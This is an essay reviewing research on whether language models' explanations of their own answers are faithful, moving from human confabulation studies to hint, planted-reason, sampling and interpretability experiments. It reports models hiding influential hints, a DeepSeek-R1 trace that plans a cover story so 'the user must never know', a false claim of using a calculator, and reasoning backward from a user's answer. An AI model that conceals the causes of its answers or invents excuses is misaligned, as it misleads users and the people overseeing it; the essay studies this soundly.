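Psychologists used this design on people first. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware that something has influenced their behaviour. *Stranger than Fiction* describes their study in which shoppers in a consumer survey chose one of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to prefer the one furthest to their right, so position largely explained their choices. When the researchers asked why they had chosen a pair, the shoppers did not mention position.

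Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices from general ideas about what usually causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. Someone who knows that people buy stockings for their quality can give quality as a reason without examining how they made their choice. A chatbot that blames outdated data could be doing the same.

Critics have disputed their general conclusion, arguing that some of the studies behind it used unsuitable statistical tests and that psychologists should ask when, rather than whether, people have access to the causes of their behaviour.

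The split-brain patient said he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken coop, but the experimenters knew what had caused his choice because they had controlled what each half of his brain saw. *Creative brains* points out that he could have said he did not know why his left hand had chosen the shovel. *Split-Brain* describes another patient, Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the experimenters showed the word "Texas" to the half of his brain that controlled that hand. His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn the hat.

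Healthy people can also explain choices they never made. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the researchers then handed back the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials secretly handed back the other one. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that people pointed out the swap in only 13% of those trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

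*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that people could recall their original choice fairly accurately and still not notice that it had been swapped, so poor memory does not fully explain choice blindness. How firmly people held the choice may matter more. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, found that people confidently justified choices they had not made when their decisions had weak internal support.

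These studies show that a fluent and sincere explanation can be false, and that an experimenter who controls the cause can detect this. They don't show that chatbots give false explanations for the same reasons. The speaking half of the patient's brain had no access to the snowy scene. A chatbot is in a similar position if its service has deleted the reasoning trace, but if the trace is still in the context, the model can draw on it. The people looking at photographs were misled about which one they had chosen, whereas a chatbot's transcript normally contains the answer it actually gave. Rates from these experiments, such as the 13%, can't be applied to language models.

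### Hints that change an answer

Turpin and colleagues applied the design to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added a bias to the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or by saying that an expert favoured one of the options. The models' answers moved towards the bias, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Those models predate the ones trained to reason at length before answering.

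Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and an answer presented as obtained without permission. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

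Young then tried the same kinds of hints on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate the Anthropic researchers had found for it. Part of that gap may come from how each study defined an acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, reports that changing the classifier alone can move a measured rate by as much as 30 percentage points.

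How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the type of hint. The models Young tested acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time and a previous answer 35.5% of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low rate for one kind of influence therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

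All these rates concern reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer, when it can still affect the answer. An outdated-data explanation comes afterwards, usually in response to a user. Either the reasoning or the later explanation might disclose a hint that the other leaves out.

Young's companion paper gets closer to what users see by checking the trace and the visible answer separately. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested:

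| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the trace contained such words in 93% of its cases, while the visible answer contained them in none of 819. A user who read only the answers would have seen no sign that the hints had influenced them.

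The 55.4% is less certain than it looks because Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a trace of thousands of tokens. Young also counted a case if the model gave the hinted wrong answer, so some may be mistakes it would have made without the hint. More importantly for the outdated-data explanation, nobody asked these models why they had chosen their answers, so the experiment can show that they left out a hint but not that they would give a false reason when asked.

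### A reason planted in the reasoning trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 requests for lists of five in which models almost always include a particular item. For example, models nearly always include Albert Einstein when listing the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The researchers then inserted a decision to leave him out, written in the first person, into the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue.

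The researchers gave one of two reasons for leaving Einstein off the list. In the extreme version, he had to be left out because he was human and the writer hated humans. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had misused his name. After the list, the researchers asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

Each of three models answered every request 100 times under each condition. This table gives the share of lists that included the usual item, then the share of follow-up replies that disclosed the planted reason:

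| Model | Item listed, nothing planted | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The first three columns of figures establish the cause, because the request was the same each time and the usual item disappeared from most lists only when the researchers had planted a decision to omit it. The last two columns show that the models seldom gave the extreme reason when asked, while Qwen3-235B gave the plausible one more than half the time.

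The models often gave a respectable reason instead of the planted one. In one reply, DeepSeek-R1 explained Einstein's absence by the list's "Primary Focus on the 20th Century", even though the same reply dated his most revolutionary work to 1905 and 1915. The explanation sounds reasonable until someone compares it with the dates, as does ChatGPT's claim that a 2021 cutoff had led it to cite a study nobody could find. DeepSeek-R1 also cited diversity of fields, although three of the five scientists on the list were physicists and a fourth, Marie Curie, appeared for both physics and chemistry.

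#### Whether the models could still see the reason

A model cannot report a planted sentence that the software has removed from the conversation. Some services delete the reasoning trace before the next turn, and Hao and colleagues do not say in their description of the method whether they kept it. If they didn't, the model's failure to disclose the sentence would show only that the sentence was missing from its context.

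The replies suggest that the trace was still there in at least some runs. Each of the three models disclosed the extreme reason in at least 24% of its replies to at least one request, and nobody would guess from the list alone that it lacked Einstein because its writer hated humans. In a conversation that the researchers print in full, DeepSeek-R1's new trace also mentions the hostile reason from the earlier one. It is unclear whether every run kept the trace, so some of the differences between the models could come from the software.

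The paper is also inconsistent about which runs included the follow-up question. One passage says the researchers asked it only when the model had left the item out, but another says they asked it after all 30,000 runs with a planted reason, and the table of disclosure rates seems to use all of them. If so, the figures include replies from models that had listed Einstein and were then asked why they hadn't.

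This could make a large difference for DeepSeek-R1, which still listed the usual item in 43.6% of the runs with a plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of the cases where there was something to disclose, not 35.3%. The rate for the extreme reason rises only from 5.1% to about 7%. So the finding that models rarely disclose the extreme reason still holds, but the finding for plausible reasons is much less secure.

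A second difficulty is that each planted passage contained both an instruction to omit the item and a reason for omitting it. The experiment shows that the whole passage changed the lists, but not that the reason contributed, and the two Qwen models obeyed the instruction about equally often whether the reason was hatred or bad publicity. A model that replied "I had decided to leave him out" would have named a large part of the actual cause, but Hao and colleagues would not have counted this as disclosure, because they required the reply to repeat the reason and present it as the model's own. They could have tested whether the reason mattered by planting the instruction alone and comparing the lists.

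#### Whether the models concealed it

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal what influenced them. The best evidence is in the same DeepSeek-R1 conversation. Before explaining Einstein's absence, the model wrote in its trace that it could not reveal its "irrational bias", planned a cover story and added, "But the user must never know." The trace contains the planted reason, so the model had that information when it gave the user a different reason.

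The conversation comes from a case study in which the system prompt told the model that its reasoning was private and that users could not see it without permission. The planted passage also said that leaving Einstein out was the model's own decision, not the user's request. A story about hiding hatred is a likely continuation when the narrator hates humans and has a private diary. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against treating a motive the prompt supplies as one the model developed itself, and the warning applies here.

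In a second printed conversation, DeepSeek-R1's follow-up trace never mentions the hatred. Instead, the model describes the list as "intentionally provocative" and looks for ways to defend it. The model may have been concealing the hatred, or it may have constructed a reason from the list, as the shoppers constructed reasons for their stockings. The disclosure rates don't separate these two possibilities from each other or from vague replies that gave no definite reason.

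In another case study, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and added a hostile instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model later explained that the user had told it to leave Lincoln out. The user had apparently written that instruction, so mentioning it revealed nothing new to the user. When the same words were in the system prompt or the reasoning trace, the model gave a scholarly reason instead. This is only one example, but it suggests that whether a model correctly names the cause of its answer can depend on where that cause appears in the conversation.

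The researchers also used contrasting pairs of examples to calculate directions in Qwen3-8B's internal states that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and dishonesty. They then measured how closely the states behind the model's explanations lined up with those directions. The strongest correlation for any item was 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.41 for dishonesty.

They take this as a sign that the false explanations follow a systematic pattern. But they did not compare these explanations with replies in which the model disclosed the planted reason, or with its explanations for ordinary lists. A polite answer to "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" might align with the sycophancy direction even if it were true. The measurements cover only the smallest of the three models, and each trait's figure is the maximum across the items, not the average. For these reasons, the measurements add little to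 the case for concealment.

### When chance made the choice

In some cases there is no reason behind an answer for the model to disclose, because the software picked the answer at random. Shkolnikov gave two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal states, so any secret choice would have been the same in every run. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

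After the software sampled an option and added it to the conversation, the models' later preferences matched that option about 99% of the time. When asked why they had chosen it, the models gave reasons for that choice. In a control, Shkolnikov wrote in the system prompt that the model had secretly chosen option 8 because the number was even. The models repeated that reason when asked.

The control shows that these models can report a reason stated in the prompt. They can do this by repeating the sentence, without any access to how the answer arose, so the control doesn't show that they can find a reason that isn't stated. The question was also rather leading. It required a sentence beginning "I chose index", followed by the number and "because", which left no natural way to say that there was no reason.

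Chance can produce wrong answers as well as arbitrary ones. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The usual sampling settings often ruled out the false answer. When they didn't, about one in five sampled answers was false, in some cases even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 1,692, a probability of 90% and 1,682 a probability of 10%, and the software picks 1,682. The immediate cause of the error is an unlucky random draw, which the conversation doesn't record. The model's training or its arithmetic may explain why the wrong number had a probability of 10%. A chatbot that blames outdated data is giving a definite cause for an error it might not have made on the next attempt.

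### Explanations after the truth comes out

When Lee showed six models their mistakes about the writers' ages, the keyword search flagged only 4 of the 603 explanations for blaming something outside the model, and three of those came from DeepSeek V4. If models had a general habit of blaming something else, it should have appeared here.

This is good evidence against such a habit in that setting. It is weaker evidence about blaming outdated data, because the task did not depend on recent facts, so old data would have been an odd excuse, and Lee had no category for it. The keyword search, which looked for claims like "the text was misleading", could also have missed replies that blamed training data. All the sessions used the same three texts, and the models ran without the system prompts and search tools of consumer products. Lee also gave the correct answers before asking for reasons, which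 may encourage a more careful reply than just saying "That's wrong."

DeepSeek V4, which mentioned stereotyping in more than half of its explanations, was also the least accurate of the six models when it saw the texts without context. Lee concludes that good self-diagnosis does not accompany good judgement. But this comparison cannot show that the diagnosis was false, because a model that relied on stereotypes more than the others would make more errors and also have more stereotyping to report. DeepSeek's mistakes fit this explanation, since it attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to one of the two adults in 38 of 42 blind sessions.

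The pattern doesn't hold across the other models either. GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate as DeepSeek, with 25% of its matches correct, but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and mentioned it in 18 of 96. DeepSeek also opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, so its self-criticism may be partly politeness.

Lee's analysis does not compare each explanation with a measured cause, though the data could supply one. In some sessions, Lee introduced the texts as answers from a community-college biology final, and Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. It stayed at 94% when Lee used a neutral description, "a written survey". The biology label therefore caused many of Claude's errors, and Lee also asked for an explanation at the end of those sessions. Someone could count how often Claude's published replies mention the label.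 If they usually cited its assumptions about formal writing instead, its explanations would be incomplete.

### An experiment on the outdated-data explanation

None of the experiments above introduces a known cause of error and then counts how often a model blames old data. The components of such an experiment already exist, and the main difficulty in combining them is preventing the model from guessing the cause from the topic of the question. A model that blamed its data for every mistake about politics and a slip for every mistake about arithmetic would often be right, but only because it had recognised the topic.

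To prevent this, researchers could choose questions of a single kind, such as who holds a title or an office, and use events on both sides of the model's cutoff. Take a model whose training data end in April 2026, with search turned off. It cannot know from those data that Spain won the men's football World Cup that summer, so it should name Argentina, the 2022 winner, as the reigning champion. But it should know that Joe Biden is no longer president of the United States. If it says that he is, something other than old data is probably responsible, and the researchers can arrange for that to happen in several ways:

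| What the researchers do | How they confirm the cause | Is "My data are outdated" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a title that changed hands after the cutoff | The model repeats the old answer in fresh chats and corrects it when the prompt includes the news | Yes |
| Add a note that names a former president as the current one | The model answers correctly without the note | No |
| Let the model answer correctly, then have software replace its answer with the former president | The software's log records the change | No |
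| Leave a correct answer alone and tell the model that it is wrong | The model gives the same answer in fresh chats | There is no error to explain |

The replaced answer is the hardest test. The transcript would look just like one from an older model with old data, so a user would find the outdated-data explanation convincing. Only someone who checked the log and the fresh chats could tell that it was false. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) already uses a similar method. It secretly swaps a word throughout a model's own reply and checks whether the model remarks on the change in the rest of the reply.

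After each answer, the researchers would reply "That's wrong." In half of the conversations they could say nothing more, because chatbots sometimes blame their data without being asked for a reason. In the other half they could add "Why did you get it wrong?" For reasoning models, the researchers would also need to run every condition both with and without the earlier reasoning trace in the context, and report the two sets of results separately. Hao and colleagues' results would be much easier to interpret if they had done this.

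A further control would separate a model's honest mistake about how it reached its answer from a tendency to agree with the user. Some models would be asked how they reached their answer without being told it was wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which adapts the choice-blindness experiment for 15 language models, includes similar controls. In one condition, the researchers tell the model that it preferred the reply it had rejected. In another, they describe its choice correctly but argue for the alternative, and in a third they describe it correctly and apply no pressure.

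Judges would then record whether the chatbot blames old data, names the planted cause, gives another cause or admits that it cannot tell. They should record these separately, as the judges in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* do with reactions to a swapped word, because one reply can mention several causes. GPT-4, for example, blamed both its cutoff and a mix-up for its asteroid number.

Suppose a model blames old data for 60% of the errors that old data caused and 55% of the errors with another cause. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the model's explanation raises the probability that old data caused the error from 50% to only 52%, which is too little to be useful. If the model blamed old data for only 5% of the errors with another cause, the probability would rise to 92%. With 400 replies to different questions in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between the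 two percentages would be at most about 7 points, small enough to tell these results apart.

Even the better result would not show whether the model's explanation was based on how its first answer arose. If "Joe Biden" appears in its earlier reply, the model may infer from the transcript that it has information about a later president, and so avoid blaming its data. That explanation would be useful, but to tell whether it was inferred this way, researchers would have to measure or change what happens inside the model.

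## Evidence from inside the model

Suppose a colleague's note has led a model to answer 1,682 to 47 × 36, and the model blames outdated data when the user objects. A reader cannot tell from the transcript whether the note influenced that explanation. The note could have done so even though the reply never mentions it, for example by making the model less likely to admit an arithmetic mistake.

Researchers could remove the note, keep the answer at 1,682 and see whether the explanation changes. If it does, the note affects the explanation, but the model might be reading the note again rather than drawing on the internal states that produced 1,682. To test whether the explanation depends on those states, researchers have to change them directly.

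### What would count as evidence

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard for such experiments and tried it on four small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models and by about 30 in the fourth. When asked why they had chosen the wrong option, three models credited the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and the other did so in 6.4%.

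The expert's opinion was therefore a known cause that the explanations nearly always left out. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether the models still used it internally while explaining themselves. Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence for a claim like that, and each has an innocent reading that needs its own control:

| Evidence | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components of the model carry most of the expert's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for writing any text | Try other components of the same kind and general importance |
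| Copying internal states from the answering stage changes the explanation | Any foreign state would disturb it | Copy states from a run in which the expert chose a different option |
| The internal states reveal which option the expert chose | The information is present but unused | Repeat the analysis with the expert's choices scrambled |

The main experiment used the third kind. A pattern within an internal state *h* can be written as a direction, *v*. Eftekharizadeh found the direction that separates one expert choice from another and removed it from the state by replacing *h* with *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v*, where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how much of the pattern *h* contains. A second version replaced that part of the state with the value it would have had if the expert had chosen differently. The effect is the resulting shift in the probabilities of the explanation's next word, divided by the shift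 caused by actually changing the expert's choice.

The effect passes only if it is distinguishable from zero, the control directions reproduce less than half of it even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, and the controls' own effects are close to zero. Eftekharizadeh set these rules before looking at the test results.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B show why the controls matter. The direction captured the expert's choice almost perfectly, and removing it had a clear effect, larger than that of removing a random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled choices reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, and the effect was only 0.28% of what changing the expert's choice would do. In another test, copying internal states had nearly the same effect when the expert's choice matched (0.194) as when it did not (0.189).

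The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass in the version that replaced part of the state. But the edits to its state were roughly three times as large as those in one control and roughly twelve times as large as those in the other, so the size of the edits could explain the result. Hao and colleagues' correlations between false explanations and a "sycophancy" direction had no comparable control.

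Eftekharizadeh concludes from these failures only that the experiments had not established a connection. The explanations could still have depended on the expert, because the edits changed the internal state at a single position and left the expert's sentence in the context, where the model could read it again. Even a clear pass would have been hard to interpret because, with the answer fixed, changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer.

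### How a model added 36 and 59

Tracing how a model reaches an answer has gone better than tracing how it explains one. In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. It correctly answered 95. They traced the calculation in four steps:

1. They trained a more readable approximation of the model, built from 30 million units called *features*. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.
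2. For this sum, they computed which features had raised the activity of which others, and which had pushed the model towards 95.
3. They worked out what the features responded to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
4. They suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check that its output changed as the tracing predicted.

The tracing showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The model then combined the two to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

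When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens." They again traced how it produced the 95, this time in the longer conversation, and found the same two paths.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the tracing showed no step in which it carried a 1 or added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to add because getting sums right helped it predict text, but it learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, which usually give the method taught at school.

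This is a convincing account of why the explanation resembles a textbook, but the tracing doesn't test it. The researchers traced how the model arrived at 95, which showed that its explanation misdescribed the calculation. They didn't trace how the model produced the sentence about carrying.

The mismatch would matter more if the answer had been wrong. Suppose the same model had answered 85 and then explained that it forgot to carry the 1. That would be false, because the model doesn't carry when it adds. The mistake would more likely have come from its estimate of the sum's size. But a teacher would accept the explanation, since a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. A plausible account of an arithmetic mistake can therefore be as false as a remark about outdated data, and much harder to catch.

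#### How far the example generalises

The last-digit features seem to be part of how this model adds in general. They also became active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

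It is harder to judge whether other explanations are equally inaccurate, because this evidence comes from one sum on a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers chose examples that their method could explain, and they say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method works on an approximation of the model, so it can miss a path. A current reasoning model might write out the carrying step before it answers, and its answer might then depend on that step.

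In the same study, when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the features show that it did. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have got a final answer of 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and it gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, or for dividing by 5, moved the model's answer away from 0.8. The model was working backward from the user's answer, which users can also test for by proposing different wrong numbers.

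### When models detect a change in their own states

Lindsey's experiments on Claude models are the best evidence that models can report something about their internal states, though the example of 36 + 59 might suggest otherwise. To find the pattern for a concept such as dust, he recorded a model's internal state just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its internal states, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected an inserted thought.

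At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before writing the word for it, because otherwise it could have identified the concept from its own reply. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never reported detecting anything.

Lindsey also checked whether the insertions simply made the model more likely to say yes. The same patterns did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. Random patterns worked less well. They had to be stronger, and the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

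The model detected only 20% of insertions, but it raised no false alarms in 100 trials, so its report of an insertion is much stronger evidence than its denial. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even then, if half of the trials contained an insertion, a report of one would raise its probability from 50% to at least 87%, while a denial would lower it only to about 44%.

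Some denials also show the influence of a cause that the model does not report. After Lindsey inserted the concept of the ocean, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The inserted concept had clearly influenced the reply. In the same way, a colleague's note could influence an explanation that doesn't mention it.

The 20% rate is also a best case, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best and told the model in the prompt what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept. A user who asks why an answer was wrong gives even less guidance.

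#### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a user questioning an answer. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but used software to fill in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or if it was an accident. The model normally answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

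This alone doesn't show that the model consulted its earlier states, because "bread" looked out of place in the transcript. So Lindsey ran the conversation again and inserted the concept of bread into the model's states as it processed the original sentence, before the filled-in word. The text was the same, but the model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and three controls narrow down the cause:

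- Inserting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so a disturbance of any kind is not enough.
- Inserting the matching concept after the filled-in word did not have it either. The concept had to be there before the word, where an intention to say it would have been.
- The model was also asked to copy out the original sentence, to check that the insertion had not simply overwritten what it was reading.

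The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other models. The conversation had not changed, so the model's account of whether it meant to say the word must depend partly on its earlier internal states. Those states had contained the concept of bread, and the account reflected this.

But the account was false, because software had chosen the word and Lindsey had planted the apparent intention. The model also invented its reason for thinking of bread, much as people invented reasons for preferring a photograph they had rejected. A model can therefore draw on its internal states when explaining itself and still name the wrong cause.

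The experiment also suggests that this ability is of limited use for ordinary mistakes. The model seems to check whether a word fits what it was about to write. If it was about to write 74 because of faulty arithmetic, 74 will pass the check, which won't show where the arithmetic went wrong. The check might be more useful after an unlucky random draw, when the software picks 1,682 although the model gave 1,692 a much higher probability. A model could then truthfully report that it had favoured another answer, though Lindsey tested words inserted from outside, not unlucky draws.

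### Knowing more than an outside observer

Even a correct self-explanation may contain only what an outsider could work out. Song and colleagues, whose work Lindsey reviews, therefore set a stricter test for introspection. A model's report about itself has to be more reliable than one a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less and no special knowledge of the situation.

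For example, suppose outdated data caused 50 of a model's 100 errors. An observer who knows the model's training cutoff and sees only the topic of each question correctly identifies the cause of 80 errors. If the model also gets 80 right, its explanations are useful to someone who doesn't know the cutoff, but they aren't evidence of introspection. Without the observer's score for comparison, 80% could easily be mistaken for self-knowledge.

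Researchers disagree about whether models have such an advantage. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, which the team took as a sign of privileged access.

Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, and every model resembles itself most. After accounting for that similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. Eftekharizadeh reports that Singh and colleagues later showed that some other positive results on introspection fail when compared with predictions based on the input alone.

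Song and colleagues' objection is strong against experiments on predicted behaviour but weaker against those on inserted concepts. An observer who reads only the text cannot know that Lindsey has inserted "dust" before the model mentions it, so the model's 20% success rate is better than that observer could achieve by guessing. Neither kind of experiment settles whether models can explain their own mistakes, because predicting a future choice and noticing an inserted concept are both different from finding the cause of an answer already given.

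### Which states a model can put into words

If models can report some internal states but not others, it would help to know which. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, introduces a way to look for them called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an internal state would affect the model's final state, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next word. For each layer ℓ, the lens is an average,

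*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>],

where *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the state in that layer at position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a state by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is important because it picks out what the model is generally ready to mention, rather than what it happens to mention in one conversation.

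In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, and the lens shows the words "halfway" and "done", although neither appears in the prompt or the reply. In other examples, the lens shows that a model has detected a bug in code or become suspicious of search results.

Only a small part of the model's internal activity shows up in this way. With that part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to a deliberate plan, which a person can describe, and the rest to the brain's adjustments to posture, which go unnoticed.

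This could explain the false account of 36 + 59. If the estimate "near 92" belongs to the larger part that the model can't put into words, the model could use it to add but be unable to report it when asked. It would then describe the textbook method instead. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies examined different models and the lens, in its basic form, finds only concepts that match a single token. Its results are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

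A model that is ready to mention something may also not mention it when asked for a cause. A model that has detected a bug in code may be well placed to report it. Detecting that its own answer was wrong is grounds for conceding the error, but the model may still have no information about why it gave that answer.

### What could support a true report about old data

The most promising internal basis for a chatbot's explanation is whether it recognises a name. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. The features behind this reply seem to be active by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress these default features and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport at random.

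This mechanism can also produce a false citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, although the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

A true explanation of that error might be, "I recognised the name but didn't know a paper by him." The model's internal states contain a signal that could support this explanation, but the tracing connects that signal to the model's first answer, and a later explanation might not use it. The same kind of error may have produced the AAAS study that ChatGPT cited to Davis, because the AAAS is well known and could plausibly have published such a study.

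However, a model's familiarity with a fact is a poor guide to whether that fact is outdated. A model with old data might name Argentina as the reigning football world champion. Its training data probably mention Argentina's 2022 victory many times, so the signal for a known answer should be strong. A chatbot that treated unfamiliarity as a sign of old data would blame its cutoff for errors about obscure facts and miss some of the clearest cases of outdated facts.

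The model would do better with a signal for the age of the source itself, but it may not have access to one. This is an inference from how models learn, not an experimental result. If a page from 2019 and a page from 2025 state the same fact in the same words, training on either changes the model in much the same way, and the model can repeat the fact without a record of either page's age.

A date in the text is different because the model can learn it as part of the fact. Suppose a model has learned that Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, and its system prompt gives the date as October 2026. It can work out that another World Cup has probably taken place, and could then truthfully say that its answer may be outdated. But anyone who knew the date could make the same inference, so this would not pass Song and colleagues' test.

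Models carry some trace of their data's overall age in the verb tenses that van Adrichem and colleagues measured. A trace for a single fact would need careful interpretation. Even if researchers could tell from a model's internal states when it learned a fact, they would not know the age of the source, because new web collections contain old pages. They would also have to show, with controls like Eftekharizadeh's, that the chatbot's explanation depends on the trace.

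Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests a way to test whether an outdated-data explanation draws on the model's internal state from before the answer. Researchers could again use software to replace a model's correct answer about the president with "Joe Biden". In some runs, they would also insert the concept of Biden into the model's states before the replaced answer. In control runs, they would insert the concept of an unrelated person at the same strength, or insert the concept of Biden only after the answer. They would then tell the model it was wrong and count how often it blames old data.

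If the model blamed outdated data much more often after the matching insertion than in the controls, its explanation would depend partly on what it had seemed about to say. The explanation would still be false, because the model's data were recent enough. If the rate stayed the same, the model might be basing its explanation on the transcript alone, or the insertion might not have changed the internal states that affect the explanation.

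## Training experiments on excuses and honest reports

Chatbots could have learned the habit of blaming outdated data by imitating people's writing, which is full of apologies and excuses. They could also have learned it in preference training, if raters reward replies that agree with the user. Or developers could have taught it directly, with example conversations and system prompts that mention the model's cutoff. More than one of these explanations may be true, and they call for different remedies.

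### Apologies from people, cutoffs from chatbots

A model trained on millions of human apologies will have learned that a reason often follows "I'm sorry". But a person who miscounts the days to 17 May doesn't blame old training data, so models probably learned that excuse from text about chatbots, or from text that chatbots wrote.

Developers and researchers train models on chatbots' replies. For example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) drew the training data for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT and donated. If the replies in such a collection mention a 2021 cutoff, a new model trained on them may learn to mention it too. This is a guess, but a developer could check it by training a second model without those remarks and comparing how the two models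 reply when told they are wrong.

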